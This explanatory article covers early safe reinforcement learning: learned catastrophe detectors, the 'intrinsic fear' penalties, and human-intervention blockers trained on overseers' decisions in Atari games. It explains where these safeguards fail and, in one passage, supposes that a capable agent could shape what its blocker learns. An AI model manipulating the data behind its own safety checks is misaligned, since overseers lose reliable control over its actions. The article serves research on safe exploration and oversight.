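# Learned catastrophe detectors and human-intervention blockers in early safe reinforcement learning

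## Why an agent that learns by trial and error needs a catastrophe detector

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards, without being told which action is right. Safe reinforcement learning deals with the harm an agent might do while learning or after deployment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise reward in problems where it is important to perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints during learning, after deployment or both.

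In this literature, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly at times, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Between 2016 and 2018, several researchers proposed training a separate classifier, called a catastrophe detector, to recognise catastrophic or dangerous states and actions so that the agent could avoid them. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) penalised the agent when the detector signalled danger, a method they called intrinsic fear. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained the detector on a human overseer's decisions and used it to block actions before they happened, a method they called human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL).

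### How the agent learns

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The new state can be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, which gives either one action for each state or a probability for each possible action. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is a point won or lost.

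The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Saunders and colleagues used 0.99, so a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now.

Many methods work through the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. An agent that knew Q exactly would only have to pick the action with the highest value. It doesn't know Q, so it starts from guesses and corrects them against its own experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, it computes a target:

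y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose the old estimate was 5, the reward was 1 and the best estimate for the next state is 10. With γ at 0.99, the target is 10.9, and the update moves the estimate part of the way from 5 to 10.9. At the end of a game there is no next state, so the target is just the last reward. An agent that dies therefore loses only the points it would have earned later, unless somebody adds a penalty.

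The agent must sometimes depart from its current best guess to discover anything new. In the usual method, ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates is best.

A table with one entry for every state and action works for a small maze but is impractical for video. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network called the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network took in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output one Q-value for each possible action. Training such a network on frames in the order they arrive is unstable, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and because the data change whenever the policy does. For example, if the best action is to move left, nearly all the new examples come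 from the left side of the screen.

Their remedy was experience replay, in which the agent stores each experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a buffer and trains on random batches from it. This mixes old and new experiences and, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) notes, allows a rare experience to be used for more than one update. In the 2013 experiments, the buffer held only the most recent million frames of a ten-million-frame run, and new experiences overwrote old ones regardless of importance, a limitation that Mnih and colleagues noted. They also clipped all rewards to +1, 0 or −1, so losing one point and losing a thousand gave the same training signal. The 2015 version of DQN played 49 games and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, computed its targets from a frozen copy of the network so that they did not shift with every update.

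Policy-gradient agents adjust the policy directly instead of ranking actions by Q-value. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced one such agent, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Its actor outputs a probability for each action, and its critic estimates the return to expect from the current state. The update makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. A3C has no replay buffer, so it stores no old experience to train on again. Several copies of the agent play at once, each in its own copy of the game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) likens the stabilising effect to that of replay, since the copies meet unrelated situations at any given moment. Because the actor works with probabilities, an action it has learned to avoid usually keeps some small chance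 of being selected.

### Why Atari

Nearly all of this work used Atari 2600 games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built the software that let researchers test agents on these games. They wanted varied, interesting problems that someone other than the experimenter had designed. The console had more than 500 games, all played with one joystick that allows 18 actions, and the change in score provides a ready-made reward. Games that run at 60 frames a second for a person could run at up to 6,000 on their emulator, which matters a great deal for agents that need millions of frames. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed how researchers were using the platform in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. By then, DQN had become its most publicised success.

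Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a catastrophe, which is an obvious defect for safety research. Saunders and colleagues note that researchers don't mind if an agent dies millions of times while mastering a game, so they had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic and see whether the agent could avoid them. Lipton and colleagues did the same by labelling every lost life a catastrophe. An Atari result can show that a method keeps an agent away from a chosen outcome, but not that anyone could list the outcomes worth avoiding on a real road.

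### Harm as the teacher, and forgetting the lesson

DQN and A3C are both model-free, meaning they learn from samples of experience without building a model that predicts what the environment will do next. Saunders and colleagues conclude that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the consequences. A network that has learned from one crash into a wall may well generalise to other walls, but the first crash still has to happen. A huge penalty doesn't prevent that crash, because the agent only receives the penalty afterwards.

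Saunders and colleagues discuss other ways around this. An agent could make its mistakes in simulation, but its lessons must then carry over to the real world, and for many tasks nobody can simulate the people involved accurately enough. It could begin by imitating a careful human, but small deviations from the human can be dangerous, and further reinforcement learning may bring back the bad behaviour. Programmers can also write the safety rules by hand. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) accepted this for a robot helicopter that must not hit the ground, but thought it unlikely to be feasible for an agent running a power grid, where far more can go wrong. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set much of the agenda by listing safe exploration among five open problems.

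Lipton and colleagues argue that even if we accept a few catastrophes while an agent learns, it will keep having them afterward. In an invented example, a DQN with a buffer of a million frames crashes 500 times in its first million frames, then learns to stop crashing. After another million frames of safe play, the new frames have overwritten every crash in the buffer. No update now lowers the estimated value of the crashing action, but thousands of updates about other things keep changing the weights that produce that estimate. The estimate therefore drifts, and if it drifts high enough, the agent crashes again.

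Even if the agent keeps every experience, those 500 crashes are only one example in 200,000 after a hundred million frames. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because the penalty is stored in the same examples that disappear. An agent that used a table would not have this problem, because its entry for a dangerous state doesn't change until the agent visits that state again. The problem arises because a neural network uses the same weights for every state.

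Training a neural network on new data can badly damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lipton and colleagues cite 1989 work by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who wrote of "catastrophic interference" in neural networks. "Catastrophic" here describes the severity of the damage, whatever the network had learned. For example, a network that has learned to read handwritten digits may lose the ability to recognize sevens after training only on the other nine digits. In safe reinforcement learning, the word also fits what is lost, because the agent forgets that something was a catastrophe.

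A separate detector can help with the forgetting because it has its own training data, which keeps examples of danger even when the agent rarely encounters them anymore. Whether it can also prevent the first catastrophe depends on where those examples come from. Intrinsic fear's detector learns from catastrophes that have already happened to the agent, and Lipton and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to stop agents repeating mistakes. In HIRL, a human blocks dangerous actions from the first frame, so the detector can learn from catastrophic actions that the agent attempted but never completed.

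### What a detector can get wrong

The detectors here are binary classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes, in this case dangerous and safe. A neural network classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as a probability of danger, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as a warning. The detector makes a false negative when it classifies a catastrophic action or state as safe, and a false positive when it classifies a safe one as dangerous.

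Moving the detector's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. For example, a detector might behave as follows on 10,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are catastrophic.

| Threshold | Catastrophic actions caught | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 600 |

The detector is right 99.4% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 and 94% of the time at 0.1. The higher threshold would suit a spam filter, but if each false negative kills a pedestrian, 0.1 is the better choice despite the extra false alarms. Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a guide when danger is rare, because a detector that never warns would be right 99% of the time here and still miss all one hundred dangerous cases.

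Even the cautious setting misses one catastrophic action in a hundred, so an agent that attempts 10,000 of them over a long training run would carry out about 100. False positives are also a problem, because an agent can't learn the game if every other move sets off an alarm. Saunders and colleagues describe a simple tuning method that starts with a very low threshold and raises it only until the agent can learn the task. Intrinsic fear needs no threshold, because the estimated probability itself sets the size of the penalty.

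### Earlier attempts, and the choice they left open

Learned safety checks predate DQN. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to run gas turbines at high power without letting the combustion chamber "hum" badly enough to cause damage. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a set threshold. Many states looked harmless by their current reward but led inevitably to a fatal transition. Before each action, a safety function therefore estimated the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took the action and then handed control to a backup policy, a controller meant to return the plant to known, safe states. In a simplified simulation, the agent safely explored large parts of the state space in both experiments, one of which used a backup policy learned from 324 steps of a teacher's control. But the simulation had only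 two state variables, fuel and humming, compared with the tens of thousands of pixels on an Atari screen, and Hans and colleagues left high-dimensional problems for later.

A 2015 survey by García and Fernández sorted this work into two groups. Some methods change what the agent tries to maximise. The new objective might, for instance, be a policy's worst-case return instead of its average. In an example the survey borrows, one policy averages 311 and another 310 (before adding the same discounted bonus to each), but the first can return as little as 44, while the second never returns less than 310. Other methods keep the objective and change how the agent explores, using either outside knowledge, such as a teacher's advice, or a measure of risk. García and Fernández acknowledge that the groups overlap, since an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

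A catastrophe detector can be used to lower the agent's reward or to block its actions. Intrinsic fear lowers the reward, while HIRL blocks the action and also penalises the agent for proposing it. Using a penalty alone only requires researchers to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, but the agent can still cause one and sometimes will while exploring. Blocking works on the first attempt and keeps working even if the agent has forgotten what it learned from the penalty, but it requires a safe substitute action and a detector that can judge every action before it takes effect.

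## What was proved and measured for intrinsic fear

The detector in intrinsic fear, called the fear model, estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The penalty is that probability multiplied by a number called the fear factor (λ). A state counts as dangerous in the training data if it occurred within a set number of steps before a catastrophe. That number is called the fear radius.

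Lipton and colleagues published an early version in 2016, which the Future of Life Institute listed among workshop papers on safe exploration. That version covered two toy problems. The final 2018 version added three Atari games and two theorems about how much the penalty can reduce reward.

### How much reward the penalty can cost

A penalty changes the problem the agent is solving, so the agent could learn a policy that is safe but bad at the task. Theorem 1 limits the resulting loss in average return η(π), which is the discounted return of a policy π multiplied by 1 − γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does η. A policy that earns 0.6 at every step has an η of 0.6.

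The danger zone is the set of states that lie within the fear radius of a catastrophe. Let π* be an optimal policy for the original task and π̃ an optimal policy for the task with the penalty. If π* is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, and the fear model is perfect, then

η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The proof is short:

1. Run π* on the task with the penalty. It pays λ whenever it is in the danger zone, which happens at most a fraction ε of the time, so its return after penalties is at least η(π*) − λε.
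2. No policy does better than π̃ on the task with the penalty, so π̃'s return after penalties is at least that high too.
3. Penalties only subtract. Without them, π̃'s return is at least as high as it was with them, which gives the bound.

For example, suppose π* has an average reward of 0.9 and is in the danger zone 1% of the time, and λ is 10. Its average reward after penalties is at least 0.8, so π̃ must average at least 0.8 on the original task.

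The same steps also show that π̃ spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. Because π̃ earns no more reward than π* on the original task, it must incur no more penalties than π* to match it after penalties. But this holds for the optimal policy under the penalty, and a DQN is not guaranteed to find that policy.

The bound is weak when λ is large. Lipton and colleagues used a fear factor of 40 in one of their toy problems. With λ at 40, the theorem is informative only if the optimal policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone. When ε is 2.5%, λε equals 1, and the loss can't exceed 1 anyway because η always lies between 0 and 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, ε would have to be no more than 0.25%, or one step in 400. In the Atari games λ was only 0.5, so if the rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most half the maximum return even if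 the optimal policy never leaves the danger zone.

A wider fear radius adds states to the danger zone and removes none, so ε can rise but never fall. This weakens the guarantee, although one experiment needed a wide radius to work at all.

Some tasks also reward the agent more the closer it gets to disaster. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets better feedback for a closer shave, which encourages it to press harder and at a steeper angle until it cuts the customer. The best barber works very close to the skin, so ε is large and the theorem guarantees little. But if some optimal policy never enters the danger zone, ε is zero and the penalty does not lower the best achievable return, however large λ is.

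### What an imperfect fear model can cost

In practice, the agent learns its fear model from a limited number of labelled states, N. Theorem 2 bounds the average return it loses by training with this imperfect model, where return includes the penalties that a perfect fear model would impose. The theorem also covers agents that plan with a discount factor γ_plan lower than the true γ. Errors in the fear model add up less when the agent looks less far ahead.

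With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most of the order of

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) · (VC + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan)

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three, because lines can split three suitably placed points into any two groups, but no set of four points can be split in all these ways.

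The expression before the plus sign accounts for classification errors. Misjudging a state changes the reward there by up to λ, and these errors can accumulate over roughly 1/(1 − γ_plan) steps. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average. The expression after the plus sign accounts for planning with the wrong discount factor. A reward of 1 at every step sums to 1/(1 − γ) under the true discount and 1/(1 − γ_plan) under the planning discount, and multiplying the difference by 1 − γ gives the expression.

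More data reduces only the part of the bound that comes from classification errors. If γ is 0.99 and γ_plan is 0.98, the part that comes from discounting is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 no matter how many states the agent has labelled, and if γ_plan is 0.95, it is 0.8. The whole bound shrinks to zero with more data only if γ_plan equals γ.

Lowering the planning discount from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the classification term in the error bound but adds 0.5, so it lowers the bound only if the classification term was above 1. The paper's appendix gives the same threshold and recommends keeping γ_plan equal to γ when λ(VC + log(1/δ))/N is below 1. Above 1, the bound is smallest at γ_plan = 0, which would give an agent that maximizes only its next reward. Lipton and colleagues advise against this because the real error may be much smaller than the bound.

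"Of the order of" also hides a large constant. In the proof, the probability that the fear model misclassifies a state is at most

3200 · (VC + log(1/δ))/N

The fear model for Cart-Pole, one of the toy problems, had four inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units, which makes about 770 adjustable weights. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with the number of weights, so 770 can serve as a rough stand-in. With δ at 0.05, the agent would need about 2.5 million labelled states before the bound on the error fell below 100%, and about 250 million to bring the bound down to 1%. With a million weights, it would need 3.2 billion labelled states just to reach the 100% mark. The theorem helps show how the loss depends on λ and N, but nobody could use it to certify a fear model of practical size.

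The analysis also assumes that some classifier in the family labels every state correctly, which is required for the error to shrink in proportion to 1/N. The experiments break this assumption because the same state can come shortly before a catastrophe in one episode but not in another, and so can receive both labels. For Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues chose a wide fear radius partly because it would produce such ambiguous states.

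The appendix deals with a further complication. The fear model learns from states that the agent visited under its old policy. Once the penalty changes the policy, the agent visits different states, where the fear model may be less accurate. This is a case of distributional shift, a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets in use. It adds another term to the bound:

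λ/(1 − γ_plan) · ∫ |ω_new(s) − ω_old(s)| ds

Here ω_old(s) and ω_new(s) are how often the old and new policies visit state s. If the new policy moves 2% of its visits from one set of states to another, the integral is 0.04, because one set loses 0.02 and the other gains 0.02. The appendix omits the factor 1 − γ that multiplies the rest of the theorem. If we restore it and set γ_plan equal to γ, the extra term with λ at 40 is 40 × 0.04 = 1.6, which is more than the highest average reward the agent could earn. More examples from the old policy don't reduce this term. Lipton and colleagues expect successive policies to become more alike as the fear model settles, which would shrink the term, but they don't prove this.

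Neither theorem limits the number of catastrophes, so the evidence on that comes from the experiments.

### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues invented Adventure Seeker to show a DQN failing at a very easy task. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. Her position is a number between 0 and 1, and she starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn she moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to her position. If she goes past either end, she falls off the hill. This is the catastrophe, and it ends the episode.

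The solution is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. The DQN quickly finds a policy like this, but as training continues it collapses into always moving right, presumably because moving right is better on most of the hill. In the 2016 version, the agent switched back and forth between the two policies, and its rate of falls settled at a constant level.

The agent with intrinsic fear used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor that rose gradually to 40 over the first 1,000 steps. Both agents used networks with one hidden layer of 128 units. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs and then kept collecting reward indefinitely.

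This is the clearest success in the paper, and Theorem 1 probably doesn't explain it. Five steps to the right cover about 0.05 of the hill, so the danger zone starts at around 0.95, or somewhat lower allowing for noise. The best policy stays as near the top as the noise permits, which may well put it in the danger zone far more than 2.5% of the time. The penalty may therefore have kept the agent lower on the hill than it needed to be. The results don't show how much lower, because an agent that never falls has no final score to compare.

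Cart-Pole is a standard test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either edge. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN again settled at a constant rate of catastrophes. In the 2016 version, it typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes per training run.

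Lipton and colleagues first tried a short fear radius here. Some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, while others kept failing. The researchers found that in the bad runs, the fear model signalled danger for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the good runs, the model often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, which suggests that it was also detecting mildly dangerous states.

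They therefore widened the radius to 20. A penalty that applies only in states where a crash is already unavoidable is not much better than a penalty for the crash, because the DQN still has to learn which earlier moves led there, and it can forget them. With a wider radius, the penalty starts while the agent can still correct its course. This explanation is plausible, but Lipton and colleagues offer it only as a suspicion, based on looking at the fear models of successful and unsuccessful runs.

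A wide radius also made training diverge at the start, because early Cart-Pole episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps and every state in them counted as dangerous. Raising the fear factor slowly from zero, over the first million steps in the 2016 experiments, fixed this by giving the agent time to survive long enough to produce some safe examples.

With these settings, intrinsic fear did far better than the plain DQN on both toy problems.

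### Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway

The Atari tests used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Seaquest, the player moves underwater, shoots fish for points and has to surface for oxygen. She dies if a fish hits her or the oxygen runs out. In Asteroids, she shoots asteroids and must avoid hitting them. In Freeway, she guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side.

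The agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than the plain DQN in all three games. On Seaquest, they earned much more reward but lost lives at about the same rate as the DQN. Lipton and colleagues call the improvements on Asteroids and Freeway more dramatic, and Seaquest is the only game where they say the catastrophe rate stayed similar. They plot the results as curves and give no figures for the size of any reduction in catastrophes.

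Their tentative explanation for Seaquest is that the agent found a policy that accepted catastrophes in exchange for more points. The small penalty makes this plausible. With a fear factor of 0.5, the penalties over the five steps before a death total at most 2.5. If the agent's rewards were clipped to 1, as in the original DQN, shooting three fish would more than offset that. In Adventure Seeker, the penalties over five fully dangerous steps would have totaled 200, while the reward is never more than 1 per step.

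The Freeway result is also mainly about reward. Random moves almost never get the chicken across, so the plain DQN scored nothing over a few thousand episodes and had no reward to learn from. The agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly, which Lipton and colleagues attribute to reward shaping, since the penalties gave it feedback long before it scored a point. It is less obvious why that feedback should lead to crossings, because a chicken that stays on the kerb never gets hit. The test had a time limit, so it shows faster learning but doesn't establish that a plain DQN would never have learned the game.

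Seaquest is the most worrying of these results when an outcome must not happen even once. Anyone who looked only at the score would conclude that the method worked well there.

### Would a simpler remedy have worked?

Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often from the DQN's memory, to keep examples of catastrophe from disappearing from the training data. The agent did no better than a plain DQN, and they conclude that intrinsic fear seems to need a danger zone.

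The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the two agents differ in more than the danger zone. Oversampling leaves the rewards unchanged, whereas intrinsic fear also adds a penalty. In Adventure Seeker, a player who falls loses only the rewards she would have collected later, and repeating that example more often doesn't make the loss any larger. A fairer test would have combined oversampling with a large penalty for the catastrophe.

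The paper also reports no comparison with an agent that receives a large penalty for each catastrophe but has no fear model. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fear model rather than the penalty. The HIRL experiments in Pong did include a penalty-only agent, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. This is some evidence that a penalty alone isn't enough, although it comes from a different game and a different kind of agent.

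### Fear penalties since 2018

Some later researchers have looked for a warning that doesn't come from the agent's own catastrophes. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward on measurements of people's pulse, which changes when the body prepares for danger, such as when someone drives too fast around a bend.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave the agent a small set of prepared examples as warnings. They tested it in Sidewalk, a simulated 3D environment where the agent sees only what is in front of it and must reach a goal without stepping into the road. Doing so ends the episode without a penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct sign that it did something wrong.

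The fear model learned from 38 dangerous examples and 38 safe ones, each a short sequence of images. To make the dangerous examples, the researchers started the agent in a safe place and moved it towards the road within three actions. In the safe examples, it took three actions in any other direction. During training, the fear model compared the agent's last three images with these examples. If the model's confidence that the images matched a dangerous example exceeded a threshold, it imposed a penalty. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method.

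Sanchez and colleagues ran each version five times for 1,000 episodes. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps, and reaching the goal sooner earned more reward.

| Agent | Average episode length | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with an earlier fear method based on single images | 61 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| PPO with fear, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
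| PPO with fear, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| PPO with fear, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

At the two lower thresholds, the agents lasted longer than PPO without fear, but the difference is modest given only five runs and reported spreads of 7 to 11 steps for these agents. At the strictest threshold, the agent was penalised only when the match was nearly certain, and its episodes were slightly shorter than without fear. Episode length is an indirect measure of safety, because an agent that circled until time ran out would get the best possible result.

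None of the agents learned the task. Their average reward stayed practically at zero, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that was given an optimal policy to start from. Sanchez and colleagues partly attribute this to PPO's poor exploration, and note that PPO without fear never reached the goal.

The earlier fear method, which judged single images, roughly halved the agent's lifespan. It imposed a small penalty at every step, even when there was no danger nearby, so the agent could reduce its total penalty by ending the episode quickly, and the quickest way to do that was to walk into the road. A fear penalty can therefore cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent if the fear model raises too many false alarms and the catastrophe itself carries no extra penalty. Intrinsic fear partly protects against this because the published algorithm also subtracts the fear factor when an episode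 ends in a catastrophe. But with enough false alarms, the penalties for staying alive could add up to more than that single subtraction.

*Including “fear” and “curiosity” in RL applied to robot navigation* combines a penalty-like signal for danger with an incentive to explore. Its "Feariosity" model restricts the robot's policy where it detects a hazard, while still encouraging the robot to visit unknown areas. It also adjusts how often the robot trains on each stored experience, according to how threatening and unfamiliar that experience was. Selectively replaying dangerous experiences had failed for Lipton's team, but Feariosity combines it with a constraint on the robot's actions. The researchers tested the system in simulation and in the real world.

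## How a human's interventions become an automatic blocker

The detector in HIRL, called the blocker, learns from the human overseer's decisions and then takes over from the overseer. Self-driving cars already had a similar arrangement, with a safety driver ready to take the wheel. In *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a talk about the method, Evans compared how far test cars drove between interventions. Google's cars averaged 5,128 miles in 2016, up from 1,244 the year before, while Mercedes' averaged about 2 miles in both years.

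Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. They don't formalise this further, so the overseer decides which actions count. The goal is for the agent to take no such action during training. Evans gave a looser definition in *Modular (“agent-agnostic”) Human-in-the-loop RL*, where an action is catastrophic if the human requires the agent's probability of taking it to stay below some small number ε. A learned classifier will always have some chance of error, so it is more likely to meet this standard than a standard of zero catastrophes.

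### One blocked move in Pong

In Pong, the overseer had to keep the agent's paddle out of a zone at the bottom of the screen. Suppose the paddle is just above the zone and the agent proposes "Down".

1. The overseer looks at the screen (the state s) and the proposed action a, sees that "Down" would take the paddle into the zone, and blocks it.
2. The game receives a safe action a\*, "Up", instead.
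3. The game returns the ordinary reward for "Up", R(s, a\*). The overseer replaces it with a large negative penalty r\*, which the agent receives along with the next screen.
4. The program stores the state and the action "Down", with a label recording that the human blocked it.

If the paddle had been higher, "Down" would have gone through, the agent would have received the normal reward, and the program would have stored the pair as safe. Each label applies to an action in a particular state, because "Up" is harmless on the same screen where "Down" is catastrophic.

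The agent gets no signal that a human intervened. In its data, pressing "Down" near the zone moves the paddle up and loses a lot of points. HIRL therefore changes the rules of the game, but the agent can learn the new rules as long as the blocking is consistent.

### From the human to the blocker

The Atari experiments began with 4.5 hours of human oversight. Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The agent started from scratch and learned throughout this phase. They then paused the game and trained the blocker on their stored decisions. In the last phase, the blocker replaced the human, and the agent kept learning for 12 to 24 hours with the game at its usual speed.

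In the general scheme, the human keeps supervising the agent until the blocker performs well on examples held back from its training. This test is sensible but limited, because those examples come from the same early period of learning as the training examples and can't be used to judge how the blocker will handle situations the agent hasn't reached yet.

Even in a simple game, the data could have gaps. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. The agent normally starts on the left of the screen, and once it had been penalised for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. Collecting examples there would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so Saunders and colleagues alternated between starting the agent on the left, in the centre and on the right. They went back to the normal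 start after the human oversight phase.

### The blocker's network and threshold

The blocker is a convolutional neural network, which finds visual patterns by sliding small filters across an image. It receives a colour image of 105 by 80 pixels, while the Pong agent plays from a grey one of 42 by 42. Because each colour pixel has three values, the blocker's input contains about 14 times as many numbers. The blocker also has no pooling layers, which many image classifiers use to shrink an image by merging neighbouring regions. The paper doesn't give a reason for leaving them out, but the choice makes sense when a few pixels separate a safe move from a catastrophe, because pooling can blur exact positions.

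The network for Pong is tiny. Two layers of four filters process the image, and two further layers of 10 units each combine the result with the agent's proposed action to produce a danger score between 0 and 1. Without the action as an input, the network would have to give "Up" and "Down" the same score for the same image.

Space Invaders and Road Runner needed a larger network, with four layers of 16 filters and two layers of 20 units. Saunders and colleagues made three other changes for these games. They gave the blocked and safe examples equal total weight, so that the network couldn't do well by ignoring the less common kind. They randomly switched off half the units during training, a standard way to stop a network from memorising its examples. They also corrected the labels by hand, reviewing episodes and checking frames where the blocker disagreed with the human, because a blocker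 that imitated the overseers perfectly would have copied their mistakes.

The blocker's caution comes from its threshold. Training alone doesn't make it cautious, because the standard training objective doesn't treat a missed catastrophe as worse than a false alarm. Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold using the catastrophes they had collected, aiming for no false negatives. They started with a very low value and raised it only as far as the agent needed in order to learn.

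An early draft of the paper, which Evans included in his slides, plots the blocker's output in Pong against the paddle's distance from the forbidden zone. The training data contained no frames with a distance below 20 (presumably in pixels), because the human had never let the paddle get that close. The blocker had little room for error because it had to stop "Down" just above 20, but blocking it much beyond 23 would have restricted the agent unnecessarily.

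Below 20, the blocker had no examples to learn from. It still blocked every "Down" there, but its scores fell as the paddle got closer to the zone. It also needlessly blocked most "Up" moves, which would have taken the paddle away from the zone. The result is reassuring for Pong, but the falling scores suggest that the network hadn't learned a rule like "the lower, the more dangerous".

### Choosing a safe substitute

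Once the blocker has stopped an action, something else has to happen in the game. Ideally the blocker would also learn which substitute the human would choose. Saunders and colleagues avoided this harder learning problem because they thought it unlikely to change their conclusions, and used a simpler rule for each game:

- In Pong, the substitute was always "Up".
- In Space Invaders, the game received the agent's own action with "Fire" removed, so "move left and fire" became "move left".
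- In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, they used action pruning. The agent received the penalty and had to choose again until the blocker accepted an action.

The rules for Pong and Space Invaders work because each game has an obvious action that avoids the catastrophe. Moving up can't take the paddle into a zone at the bottom, and a player who doesn't fire can't shoot a barrier. Road Runner is harder because the safe direction depends on the position of the Coyote chasing the player.

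The blocker never stopped the action with the lowest danger score, however high that score was, so that the agent always had a move. If every available action is catastrophic, the blocker therefore lets one through. Even a perfect blocker could not prevent a catastrophe at that point and would have had to intervene earlier.

### Any learning algorithm, and permanent supervision

HIRL only handles the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the game. It doesn't depend on how the agent picks actions or updates its network, so it works with DQN, A3C and agents that build a model of their environment. Researchers can also reuse a blocker on a new agent without repeating the human oversight. But the new agent may reach states that the old one never did, so the blocker may be less reliable there.

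Treating the agent as a black box might cause a problem with more capable agents, though it doesn't with Atari agents. The agent's behaviour generates the blocker's training data, so an agent that understood this could influence what the blocker learns. Evans suggested shutting down an agent if the classifier was learning too slowly, or running simpler agents in the same environment and comparing the data.

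The blocker stays on permanently because the agent can't be relied on to stop proposing catastrophes. One reason is exploration. The Space Invaders agent still acted at random 1% of the time in the second half of its 2.5 million training steps, or about 12,500 times. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which further training can make the agent forget how to avoid catastrophes. This doesn't affect the blocker because Saunders and colleagues stopped training it before it took over from the human.

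Saunders later said, in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), that the agent should eventually learn a policy that avoids proposing blocked actions and should then be safe to deploy. This is most plausible for an agent that has stopped learning and exploring. In Pong, the rate of attempted catastrophes fell to zero only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice.

### When a human can intervene in time

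Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if the agent can still avert it by changing course just before it happens. Entering the forbidden zone in Pong is locally avoidable because the paddle can move up at the last moment. Losing a point often isn't, since the mistake that caused it may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseers didn't need to be good at the games, only to notice when a catastrophe was about to happen and know how to avert it.

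This is a big restriction. A fast car has to brake for an obstacle much sooner than a slow one, and Evans gives a truck speeding on a slippery road as a case that is hard to block. Intrinsic fear had the same problem in Cart-Pole, where a warning five steps before the pole fell was apparently too late. Evans adds that in some Atari games, avoiding every death while still scoring points would require playing very well from the beginning, so an overseer who only blocks bad moves probably couldn't do it.

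Evans suggests that the human could leave a safety margin by blocking actions well before they become dangerous. This would allow for human error and might give the blocker a simpler rule to learn. But the agent would lose some freedom, and it might lose most of the reward in a task like the robot barber's, where the best work happens close to the danger.

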